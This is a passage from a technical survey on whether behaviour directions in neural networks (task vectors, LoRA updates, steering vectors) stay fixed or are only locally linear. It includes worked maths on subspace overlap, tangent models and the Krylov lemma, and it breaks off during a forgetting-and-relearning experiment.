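# Fixed global directions or local linear structure: the geometry of learned behaviours in neural networks

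## The question, its terms and what each view predicts

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, an algorithm that measures the network's error on examples (the loss), computes which way to change each weight to reduce that error, changes the weights slightly and repeats. Developers first pre-train a large language model at length on general text. They then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a narrower set of examples to teach it a skill or change how it behaves.

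Researchers have repeatedly found that they can add, strengthen or remove a learned behaviour by moving a network along a straight line, or within a space of very few dimensions. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since fine-tuning can alter billions of weights at once. It is still disputed whether such a line is a lasting property of the network, the same wherever one measures it, or describes the network only near the place of measurement, as a tangent describes a curve near the point where it touches. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) posed the question in these terms in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*.

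Whether a direction is fixed or local matters to anyone who relies on it. Suppose a developer finds the direction along which a chatbot becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests, and builds a monitor that uses it. If the direction is fixed, the monitor keeps working after the next round of training, on unfamiliar prompts and late in a conversation. If it is local, the developer has to find it again each time, and the old monitor may stop working without any visible sign.

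### Two spaces

A network's weights, written as one long list, are the coordinates of a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. Each point, usually written θ, is one complete setting of the network. A training run traces a path through this space, and a checkpoint is a saved point on that path. The parameter space of GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, has about 1.5 billion dimensions, and that of GPT-3 has 175 billion.

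Activation space is smaller and belongs to a single layer. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the most studied activations are those of the residual stream, a vector kept for each position in the text, to which every layer adds a contribution. In GPT-2-XL this vector has 1,600 entries. A point in activation space is therefore the state of one network, at one layer, at one position in one text. Different inputs give different points, so a large set of inputs gives a cloud.

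A move in parameter space alters the network for every input until someone reverses it, whereas a move in activation space leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only while someone keeps applying it.

### Task vectors, LoRA updates and steering vectors

The oldest of the three techniques at issue came from a problem of cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to fine-tune GPT-3 without storing a fresh copy of 175 billion weights for every task. They froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained only an addition to it:

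W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ but can act along only r independent directions. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. On WikiSQL, a test that asks for database queries in answer to plain-English questions, LoRA reached 73.4% accuracy by training 4.7 million parameters, and full fine-tuning reached 73.8%. The difference is within the fluctuation that Hu and colleagues report. When LoRA adapted the query and value matrices, rank 1 did about as well as rank 64.

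LoRA limits how many directions each matrix update can use, and training determines which ones. Its success shows that a low-rank change is enough for the tasks tested, but not that another run, or the same run a thousand steps later, would use the same directions.

Task vectors take a whole fine-tuning run and treat it as one arrow. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, then added a multiple of the difference back to a network:

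τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, and θ_new = θ + λτ

Here λ sets how far the weights move along the task vector, and a negative λ moves them the opposite way. In their best-known example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic text it generated from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and the share fell to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector with the same length in every layer changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the drop in toxicity came from the task vector's direction rather than its length.

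Steering vectors belong to activation space. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one activation from the other at a chosen layer. They then added the difference, scaled by a coefficient c, while the model processed some unrelated prompt:

h → h + c(h₊ − h₋)

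Adding the love-minus-hate vector made the model continue a hostile opening with a declaration of affection. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

A single pair of prompts can differ in incidental ways, so most later work averages over many pairs. The difference-in-means vector subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. Panickssery and colleagues called their version contrastive activation addition (CAA). A steering vector can also come from training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors and low-rank adapters on pairs of responses with and without a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees.

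The three techniques are closer relatives than their histories suggest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, wrote them as one formula for the change that a layer's output h undergoes when its input is x:

Δh = m₁ΔW x + m₂Δb

Fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW and perhaps the layer's constant term by Δb, LoRA sets ΔW = BA, and steering changes only Δb. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of these changes. A steering vector thus shifts every activation by the same amount in the same direction, while the shift from a weight change depends on the input. The output of a rank-1 LoRA update always lies along the single column of B, but its size and sign depend on the product of A and the input. Later non-linear layers can also change the direction of the shift. A fixed direction in parameter space therefore need not produce a fixed direction in activation space.

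### How to compare directions

The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Projection mass compares a vector with a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. It is the share of the vector's squared length that lies inside:

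projection mass = ‖Pv‖² / ‖v‖²

where P projects v onto the subspace. The vector (1, 2, 2) has squared length 9, of which 5 lies in the plane of the first two axes, so that plane holds 5/9 or 56% of it. Against a single line, projection mass is simply the cosine squared, which makes it look stricter: a cosine of 0.5 is a projection mass of only 0.25.

Comparing two subspaces takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Subspace overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles. It is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. A floor and a wall of a room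 share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. When the subspaces differ in dimension, Hu and colleagues divide the sum of squared cosines by the smaller dimension, so an overlap of 1 means the larger subspace contains the smaller.

Effective rank is the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for most of the variance, often 90%, in a set of vectors, such as the gradients from a hundred batches of training data. Directions are counted in order of how much variance they account for. If they account for 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the first two total 85% and the first three total 95%, so the effective rank at a 90% threshold is 3. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of vectors sampled, however many dimensions they have.

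The Jacobian is the tool that gives "local" a precise meaning. It is the matrix of first derivatives of a function at one point, and it supplies the best linear prediction of what a small step will do there. A toy function shows both its use and its limits:

f(x, y) = (x², xy), with Jacobian rows (2x, 0) and (y, x)

At the point (1, 2), the predicted change in the output for a step of 0.1 in x is (0.2, 0.2), and the true change is (0.21, 0.2). For a step of 1, the predicted change is (2, 2) and the true change is (3, 2). At (3, 2), the same step of 0.1 gives a predicted change of (0.6, 0.2), which points in a different direction. In a network, multiplying the Jacobian of a layer's activations with respect to the weights by a small weight change gives the resulting shift in activations, to first order. Mathematicians call this shift the pushforward of the weight change.

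### What chance alone would give

None of these numbers means much without a baseline. Draw a unit vector at random in d dimensions. Its squared cosines with the d coordinate axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. The axes are not special, so the same average holds against any other direction, and the typical size of the cosine is

1/√d

In GPT-2-XL's residual stream, with d = 1,600, that is 0.025. In its parameter space it is about 0.00003.

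The subspace baseline follows from the same argument. A random direction keeps an average share r/D of its squared length inside an r-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space. Averaging over the r directions that span a second subspace gives an expected overlap of

r/D

Two random 32-dimensional subspaces of the parameter space of a network with 500,000 parameters overlap by 0.000064 on average. Intuition from ordinary space is misleading here, because two random planes in three dimensions overlap by 2/3 on average. The overlap of 0.5 between a floor and a wall is therefore below chance.

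Both baselines assume that every direction is equally likely, which is not true of activations. Xu and colleagues build on earlier evidence that a language model's activations lie near a low-dimensional region, and two unrelated vectors drawn from such a region can have a cosine far above 1/√d. A fairer control uses random vectors drawn from the model's own activations, or a steering vector recomputed after shuffling the labels on the examples.

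The other caution is that two subspaces can overlap far more than chance and still differ substantially. An overlap of 0.1 in that 500,000-parameter network is more than 1,500 times the chance level, but it leaves nine-tenths of the subspace unaccounted for. One can truthfully cite that figure as strong evidence of shared structure or as evidence of drift. It helps to have a ceiling to compare against as well as the chance level. Estimating the direction twice at the same checkpoint, from two halves of the data, provides one. If the two estimates have a cosine of 0.9, then a cosine of 0.88 between two checkpoints shows no drift worth mentioning, while 0.4 shows a great deal.

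### The two views

Let v(p) be the direction measured at p, where p is a checkpoint, a training run, an input or a context.

On the fixed view, a behaviour has one direction v, or one small subspace. At every p, v(p) equals v up to estimation noise, and a step along v changes the behaviour in the same way. On the local view, each p has a direction v(p) that predicts the effect of small steps from p, and this direction may vary with p.

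Both views include local linear structure, and the fixed view adds only the claim that v(p) stays the same. A successful demonstration at a single checkpoint with a few similar prompts therefore fits both views equally well.

Every smooth function is approximately linear close to any given point, so the mere existence of local linear structure is not a finding about networks in particular. The local view becomes an empirical claim when it adds that the linear region is wide enough to use, or that a few dimensions account for most of the effect. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave an early argument of this sort for parameter space. They replaced vision-language models with linear approximations around the models' pre-trained weights, fine-tuned the approximations, and found that the resulting task vectors combined better than those from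 ordinary fine-tuning.

The fixed view is defined by a geometric claim, that the directions coincide, and a claim about effects, that a direction found in one place also works in another. The two claims need different tests, and one can hold without the other. Two weight changes at right angles can produce the same behaviour, since a large network has many ways to compute the same thing. A direction that matches perfectly can still lose its effect if later layers have changed how they use it.

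### Five meanings of "fixed"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which researchers use for at least five different claims.

A direction can be fixed over training time, meaning that the direction found at one checkpoint is still the right one at a later checkpoint. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) made an early claim of this kind, reporting that the directions in which the loss curves most sharply span a subspace that stays roughly the same during training. That result concerns the training loss as a whole, not any particular behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues studied something closer to behaviour. They took task vectors from intermediate points of fine-tuning and found that these converge rapidly to the final direction. But the intermediate and final vectors start from the same pre-trained weights, so the final one contains the intermediate one, and some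 agreement is built in. If every step of a run were equally long and pointed in an independent random direction, the displacement at the halfway mark would still have a cosine of about 0.71 with the final displacement. Their stronger evidence is that when they added two intermediate vectors to a model, the resulting accuracy levelled off after only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

A direction is fixed across training runs if separate runs with different random seeds, or different data for the same behaviour, arrive at it. The cosine between the weights of two networks is not very informative if they started from different random values, because renumbering the units inside a layer and rearranging the weights to match gives exactly the same function at a distant point in parameter space. Ilharco and colleagues did all their arithmetic on models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights.

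A direction can be fixed across inputs, meaning that one vector shifts the behaviour in the same way on every prompt. Steering usually assumes this, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the assumption to findings that truthfulness, refusal and sentiment each appear as linear directions in activation space. A vector that helps strongly on 70% of prompts and backfires on the rest will still look useful if only its average effect is reported.

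*Across contexts.* The question to the model stays the same, but the context changes, such as the instructions before it, the persona the model has adopted or the earlier turns of the conversation. A researcher who extracts a vector from short isolated prompts and applies it in a long chat assumes that the behaviour has the same direction in both.

Linearity over the distance moved means that doubling the step doubles the effect. Xu and colleagues tested this on two language models of 7 and 9 billion parameters by varying the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and ordinary weight changes. They tracked the log-odds that a model prefers an answer showing the target concept over one showing its opposite. For all three techniques, the log-odds rose in a nearly straight line at small strengths, then bent and flattened out. The ability to give coherent, on-task answers was highest near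 zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction. Ilharco and colleagues had run into the same limit. For their image models, they tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the largest that preserved at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task.

| Meaning of "fixed" | The fixed view predicts | The local view predicts | Measurement that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over training time | Directions found at early and late checkpoints coincide | Agreement decays as training goes on, and old directions lose their effect | Overlap between subspaces estimated afresh at each checkpoint; projection mass of later weight changes on the early subspace |
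| Across training runs | Runs that learn the same behaviour find the same direction | Each run finds its own direction, even when the behaviour matches | Cosine and overlap between runs from the same starting weights; the effect of one run's direction in another run's network |
| Across inputs | One vector has the same effect on every input | The effect varies in size and sometimes reverses | Effect measured input by input, with the share of reversals; cosine between vectors computed from single inputs |
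| Across contexts | A vector from short prompts works under other instructions and late in a conversation | The direction for the same behaviour turns as the context changes | Cosine between vectors extracted in each context; the effect of an old vector in a new context |
| Over the distance moved | The effect stays proportional to the step, however large | The effect is proportional near the start, then bends or reverses | Effect plotted against strength and compared with the Jacobian's prediction |

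### A shared subspace is less than a shared direction

Several of the measurements in the table compare subspaces. A high overlap between subspaces does not imply a shared direction, because two arrows on a tabletop lie in the same plane even when they are at right angles. Knowing that a behaviour always lies in the same ten dimensions greatly narrows the search, but it is not enough to determine which direction to push in.

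Suppose two training runs each produce a vector in a random direction within the same ten-dimensional subspace of a million-dimensional parameter space. Their typical cosine is 1/√10, about 0.32. For random vectors in the full space, it is only 0.001. Against that baseline, 0.32 looks like overwhelming evidence for a common direction, even though the runs share only the subspace. A cosine is evidence for a shared direction only if it is higher than the shared subspace alone would produce.

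Hu and colleagues compared the A matrices of a rank-8 and a rank-64 LoRA update for the same task, in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. The leading direction of each overlapped by more than 0.5, while the others did not. For single directions, overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so 0.5 corresponds to 45 degrees, which is far closer than chance but well short of identical. Two rank-64 runs with different seeds also shared some leading directions, while two random matrices shared none. Hu and colleagues interpret the unshared directions as mostly noise picked up during training, and the strong results at rank 1 support this reading. If so, most of LoRA's nominal subspace is noise, and the part worth comparing across runs is much smaller than the rank suggests.

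A subspace claim also weakens as the subspace's dimension r grows, and at r = D the subspace contains every vector by definition. In a space of a million dimensions, 80% projection mass on a ten-dimensional subspace is impressive, but a random vector would have about that much on a subspace of 800,000 dimensions.

Because the five meanings are separate claims, both views can be right about the same direction. A steering vector might work on every prompt tested and still need replacing after the next fine-tuning run, which would make it fixed across inputs but local over training time. Another might point the same way at every checkpoint but stop working when scaled up too far. Evidence about one meaning also doesn't carry over to the others, so testing a vector on a thousand prompts at one checkpoint doesn't show whether it will work at the next.

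## Theory: when weight changes act linearly and why the useful direction moves

Part of what happens between one checkpoint and the next follows from calculus alone. Start at a checkpoint θ₀ and change the weights by a small vector δ. To first order, the network's output for an input x becomes

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)δ

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. The loss L has a similar expansion, here with one more term:

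L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The vector g is the gradient, which holds the first derivatives of the loss, and gᵀδ is its dot product with δ. The matrix H is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives and describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Without the last term, the prediction is linear, and the best direction for a small step is −g. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko use first-order expansions of this kind to explain random weight changes and the activation shifts that weight changes cause.

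The Hessian term limits how far the linear prediction reaches. Take a loss with only two weights:

L(x, y) = ½x² + 2y²

At the point (1, 0.25) the gradient is (1, 1), and the loss curves four times as sharply in y as in x. For a downhill step of 0.1 times the gradient, the linear prediction is that the loss falls by 0.2, and it actually falls by 0.175. For a step of 0.4 times the gradient, the predicted reduction is 0.8 and the actual reduction is 0.4. At 0.8 times the gradient, the predicted reduction is 1.6, but the step overshoots the minimum and the loss is unchanged.

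The same arithmetic holds for any quadratic loss. Moving a distance s along the negative gradient lowers the loss by s‖g‖ − ½s²κ, where g is the gradient at the starting point and κ is the curvature along that line. The gain peaks at s = ‖g‖/κ, where it is half of what the linear term predicts. A direction therefore stays useful for longer when the gradient is large and the curvature is small. A pre-trained network is a good starting point in this respect, because its gradient on a task it has not yet learned is still large.

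*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard decomposition of the Hessian to split the loss's curvature into two parts. One part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, comes from the function that turns outputs into a loss, such as squared error. The other contains the second derivatives of the network itself. If the output is linear in the weights, this second part vanishes but the Gauss-Newton part does not. The direction that best reduces the loss can therefore still vary from one point in weight space to another, even when the network's outputs respond linearly to weight changes.

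### The linearised model

A researcher can remove the network's own curvature by treating the first-order expansion as a model in its own right:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

This is the linearised, or tangent, model. It is linear in the weights but not in the inputs, since J(x) can be as complicated a function of x as the original network. Theorists have shown that for certain networks the approximation becomes exact throughout training as the layers grow infinitely wide. It may not hold in networks of ordinary width.

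Task vectors add exactly in their effect on the outputs of the tangent model, because multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum:

J(x)(α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = α₁J(x)τ₁ + α₂J(x)τ₂

The equation holds for every input, so adding task 2's vector shifts the output by α₂J(x)τ₂ even when x comes from task 1. Porrello and colleagues measure the damage as the squared length of that shift, α₂²‖J(x)τ₂‖², which linearity does not guarantee to be small.

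A model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, illustrates the problem. Its Jacobian with respect to the weights is the input. Let task A have the single input (1, 0) and task B the single input (1, 1), and suppose each task requires its output to rise by 1. Adding τ_A = (1, 0) to the weights achieves this for A, and adding τ_B = (0, 1) achieves it for B. The two vectors are perpendicular, and their effects add exactly. But τ_A also raises B's output by 1, so adding both vectors raises it by 2, twice the required amount.

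Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that two tasks do not interfere in the tangent model exactly when each task vector is perpendicular to the Jacobian on the other task's inputs, that is, when J(x)τ₂ = 0 for every input x of task 1 and J(x)τ₁ = 0 for every input x of task 2. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) had already proposed this product of Jacobian and task vector as a key indicator in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*. The angle between the task vectors is a weaker guide. In a practical counterpart of the toy example, *Task Vector Bases* (2025) reports that vectors made orthogonal by principal component analysis sometimes merged much worse than vectors that were not.

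### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave the absence of interference a name and a definition that doesn't mention linearity. A network is weight disentangled at θ₀, for a set of task vectors τ₁, …, τ_T whose tasks have separate inputs, if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_tτ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + α_iτ_i) when x belongs to task i

and the output equals f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. In words, each task vector changes the network's behaviour on its own task's inputs and nowhere else. The change on those inputs can be as non-linear as it likes.

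They used this definition to test a popular explanation of task arithmetic, namely that fine-tuning moves a pre-trained network so little that it never leaves the region where the tangent model is accurate. Their networks were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and they fine-tuned them on eight image-classification tasks. If the explanation were right, the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning should work just as well inside the tangent model. They did not, and accuracy on single tasks fell significantly for networks of every size. The results for the smallest network show what happened when they combined the vectors:

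| Network that receives the vectors | Fine-tuning that produced them | Average accuracy after adding all eight | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no vectors added | none | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Original | ordinary | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Tangent model | ordinary | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Tangent model | of the tangent model itself | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

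Moving the ordinary task vectors into the tangent model lowered accuracy by 14 points, so task arithmetic in the original network also relies on the non-linear part. Yet the tangent model kept more of each task's own accuracy and forgot more thoroughly, which indicates less interference. Fine-tuning the tangent model directly recovered most of the lost skill and kept the cleaner separation. The advantage shrank with scale. In the largest network, accuracy after addition was 88.5%, against 85.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Linear Layers Only Is a Simple yet Effective Way* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that linearised fine-tuning takes about twice the time and training resources and performs worse on single tasks.

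In the tangent model, gradient descent produces a task vector that is a weighted sum of the training examples' Jacobians, so its effect on a new input x depends on products of the form J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, where x′ is a training example. If these products are negligible for inputs from different tasks, training on one task barely changes the model's outputs on the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues decomposed the matrix of these products into component functions and examined one pair of tasks closely. The components that a CLIP network used to classify satellite scenes were concentrated on satellite scenes and much weaker on photographs of cars.

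This separation comes from pre-training. When the same researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of the smallest network, the copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their individual tasks, but adding their task vectors together gave a network with 5.5% accuracy, about the same as the untrained network. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still lists how pre-training produces the separation as an open question.

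Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for disentanglement. They argue that the tangent model is disentangled if each task relies on its own internal features and shares none with the others, though they concede that this rarely holds in practice. As indirect support, they show that the columns of a pre-trained CLIP network's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular, but random columns with 768 entries, the width of that network, would typically be within about 2° of perpendicular too. Their stronger evidence is that adding a penalty during fine-tuning to push the columns of the weight update towards right angles consistently improved several methods of task arithmetic. Porrello and colleagues penalised the interference term α²‖J(x)τ‖² itself, using a compressed summary of the other tasks' Jacobians in place of their data, and also reported better task addition and subtraction. Their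 models were already linearised, so the improvement shows how much interference remained after linearisation.

Disentanglement is a property of a particular checkpoint and set of task vectors, and it holds only within a limited distance of that checkpoint. In CLIP, the disentanglement error, which measures how often predictions on one task change when the other task's vector is added, was small near θ₀ and rose once the multipliers on both task vectors exceeded 1.

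### Which tasks combine

The tangent model describes CLIP poorly, so a theory of task arithmetic in ordinary networks cannot rely on it. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory without it for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on binary classification. Each task depends on a single input pattern, represented by a unit vector μ, and an example's label is determined by whether μ or −μ occurs more often. The number α = μ₁ᵀμ₂ describes how two tasks are related. Li, Zhang and colleagues add the first task vector in full and the second multiplied by λ.

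For tasks that are unrelated (α = 0) or aligned (α > 0), they prove that the combined network does well on both if λ is at least 1 − α plus a small constant and not too large. Two tasks with α = 0.5 need only about half of the second vector, because the first already provides part of the same change. For contradictory tasks (α < 0), they find no suitable λ. A negative λ, which subtracts the second vector, removes an unrelated or contradictory task while preserving the first. Closely aligned tasks are hard to separate this way because they share what the subtraction would remove.

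The researchers checked the pattern in a larger image network that had to tell odd digits from even ones. The digits were red or green, and they controlled how colour correlated with parity. In the first task, odd digits were mostly red. In the second, colour was unrelated to parity, mostly followed the first task's pairing, or mostly reversed it.

| Relation of the second task to the first | Accuracy on first and second, best λ for keeping both | Accuracy on first and second, best λ for removing the second |
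|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 91.8% and 88.4% (λ = 1.4) | 95.0% and 50.3% (λ = −0.6) |
| Aligned | 95.6% and 92.5% (λ = 0.2) | 95.2% and 90.5% (λ = 0) |
| Contradictory | 79.5% and 62.5% (λ = 0.6) | 94.2% and 5.0% (λ = −1.0) |

Subtraction seems to have left the network in the last row judging almost purely by the first task's colour rule, which would explain its 5.0%. In the contradictory setting of Li and colleagues, 95% of odd digits were red in the first task and 5% in the second, so a network that used only that rule would score 95% on the first task and 5% on the second. A network that had simply forgotten how to tell odd from even would score 50%, as in the first row.

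Li and colleagues also prove that a rank-1 approximation of each weight update preserves these guarantees. This agrees with the success of LoRA at very low ranks, but they note that the rank of 1 reflects their assumption of one pattern per task. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that subtracting a task vector from a wide fine-tuned network raises its expected error. Subtracting the whole vector restores the pre-trained weights, so this shows only that fine-tuning lowered the expected error.

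### Task vectors as approximate gradients

None of this explains why the displacement from a whole fine-tuning run should behave like one meaningful direction. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, answer with the algebra of gradient descent. Suppose fine-tuning uses the entire training set for each update, so that one epoch, or pass through the data, is a single step. After one epoch with step size η,

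τ = −ηg₀

so the task vector is exactly the downhill gradient at the pre-trained weights, scaled by η. Adding the vectors of several tasks, each multiplied by α, is then identical to one step of training on all the tasks together with step size αη.

The identity breaks at the second step. The weights have moved by −ηg₀, so the gradient has changed by about −ηHg₀, and two steps add up to

τ ≈ −2ηg₀ + η²Hg₀

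For two tasks A and B with α = 1, joint training computes each task's gradient at weights already changed by steps for the other task, while separate fine-tuning does not. After two steps, the merged and jointly trained networks differ by η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A), up to sign and smaller terms, where each product is one task's curvature times the other's gradient. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap remains of order η² for any fixed number of epochs.

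They also bound the gap for simple feed-forward networks, but only loosely. The bound grows with the square of the number of epochs and, for smooth activation functions, with the cube of the product of the layers' norms. With twelve layers of norm 2, that product is 4,096 and its cube is about 69 billion. Such a loose bound can't establish that the gap is small in a real network, so the evidence for that is empirical.

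On seven image-classification benchmarks, merging networks after one epoch of fine-tuning gave accuracy competitive with merging fully trained ones. The first epoch usually contributed the largest share of the summed gradient lengths, and gradients from the first five epochs kept a cosine above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. That still allows angles of up to about 37°, so the gradient could turn considerably. The exact theory also assumes full-batch gradient descent. In practice, people fine-tune on small random batches and often use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the result and adds that the weight changes within each layer are intrinsically low-rank.

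### The Krylov lemma

The extra term η²Hg₀ is the start of a pattern that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko work out in full. They study recovery displacements, the weight changes produced by briefly retraining a network on a task it has forgotten, but their argument applies to any short run of gradient descent. It concerns the first meaning of "fixed", over training time.

Assume that the loss is quadratic, with its minimum at θ* and a Hessian H that is the same everywhere:

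L(θ) = ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

Its gradient at step t is g_t = H(θ_t − θ*). Gradient descent moves the weights to θ_t − ηg_t, and substituting this into the formula for the gradient gives

g_{t+1} = g_t − ηHg_t = (I − ηH)g_t

where I is the identity matrix. Every step multiplies the gradient by the same matrix, so

g_t = (I − ηH)ᵗg₀

For t = 2 this expands to g₀ − 2ηHg₀ + η²H²g₀, and each further step brings in one more power of H. The total displacement after T steps is −η times the sum of the gradients, so it lies in the span of

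g₀, Hg₀, H²g₀, …, H^{T−1}g₀

This is a Krylov subspace. The gradient keeps its direction only if g₀ is an eigenvector of H; otherwise the first step changes its direction.

The two-weight loss from the start of this section has H = diag(1, 4), the matrix with 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the gradient's first entry by 0.9 and its second by 0.6:

| Step | Gradient | Angle from the x-axis |
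|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 45° |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.6) | 34° |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.36) | 24° |
| 10 | (0.349, 0.006) | 1° |

Descent removes the error in the steep direction first, leaving the error in the shallow one. If the run continues to the minimum, the total displacement is −(1, 0.25), which lies 31° from the line of the initial gradient. The component along that line accounts for 74% of the displacement's squared length. The initial gradient is therefore a decent guide to the whole run but a poor guide to its tenth step. If the initial gradient were g₀ = (1, 0), an eigenvector, it would shrink without turning.

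A tangent model trained with squared error exactly satisfies the lemma's assumption of a constant Hessian, because H is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the training data, with every Jacobian evaluated at θ₀. The lemma therefore applies to the model in which task vectors add perfectly. The direction that best reduces the loss still generally turns during training in this model, so additive effects are not evidence that a useful direction stays fixed over training.

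### What the lemma leaves open

In an ordinary network the Hessian changes along the path, so the displacement involves products of different Hessians, such as H₁H₀g₀, instead of powers of a single one. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko therefore treat the lemma as an approximation for runs short enough that H hardly changes, which they believe holds for their own runs of up to 100 small steps. The lemma also describes only plain gradient descent, and an optimiser like Adam would change the path's direction in other ways.

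The lemma is sometimes less informative than its conclusion suggests. T steps of gradient descent on any loss stay within T dimensions, because a sum of T gradients lies in their span. In a network with 500,000 weights, a hundred steps therefore always fit into a hundred dimensions. The lemma identifies these dimensions but doesn't show that ten of them would be enough. Likewise, any finished displacement is a single vector, so a single line contains it in hindsight. The lemma shows that the gradient at the start does not already point along that line unless it is an eigenvector.

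A gradient can turn while staying within a fixed subspace. If we add a third weight to the example, so that H = diag(1, 4, 9), and start from g₀ = (1, 1, 0), the gradient turns as before but its third entry stays at zero, so the whole run stays in the plane of the first two weights. More generally, the weight changes stay in a subspace U if g₀ lies in U and H maps U into itself (HU ⊆ U). If H had an entry of 1 linking the second weight to the third, Hg₀ would be (1, 4, 1) and the run would leave the plane after its first step.

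A weaker form of the fixed view, as a claim about subspaces, is therefore still consistent with the lemma. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko assert that the Hessian of a deep network at a forgotten checkpoint does not map a task's subspace into itself. This is an empirical claim that no theorem about quadratics can settle. They support it by measuring the subspace of a task's leading gradients, which drifted substantially within 100 steps of retraining.

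## Experiments that follow the weights during training

Only measurements along a real training run can show whether a task's gradients stay in the same few dimensions while the weights change. These measurements also need a reference weight change that demonstrably improves the task, so that a researcher can measure how much of that change lies in a given subspace. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko produced such a change by making a network forget a task and then teaching it the task again. Their experiments test whether directions stay fixed during training.

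### Forgetting a task and relearning it

They began with a transformer of four layers and about 500,000 weights, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The network learned to copy a sequence of digits, reverse it, sort it, or do modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. Training had three phases:

1. 20,000 steps on an equal mixture of the four tasks.
2. 10,000 steps on one task alone, which made the network much worse at others.
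3. Up to 100 steps on the original mixture. The weight change over this phase is the recovery displacement.

At the end of the first phase, each task's gradients had an effective rank between 2 and 8. The leading gradient subspaces of different tasks overlapped by 0.11 on average, against about 0.00006 for random subspaces. The subspaces were thus far from random but still close to perpendicular, which did not protect the tasks from each other. In the second phase, accuracy on the worst-affected task fell by between 0.56 and 0.95, even for pairs of tasks whose subspaces overlapped by less than 0.10. (Accuracy here is the share of answers that are right in every digit.)

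Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call the span of a task's leading gradient directions its task plane, although it usually has more than two dimensions. They estimated the plane at the start of recovery and again during it. Within 100 steps, its overlap with the starting plane fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. The planes of two different tasks overlap by 0.11 at a single checkpoint, so by this measure a task's plane soon became almost as different from its starting plane as from another task's plane.

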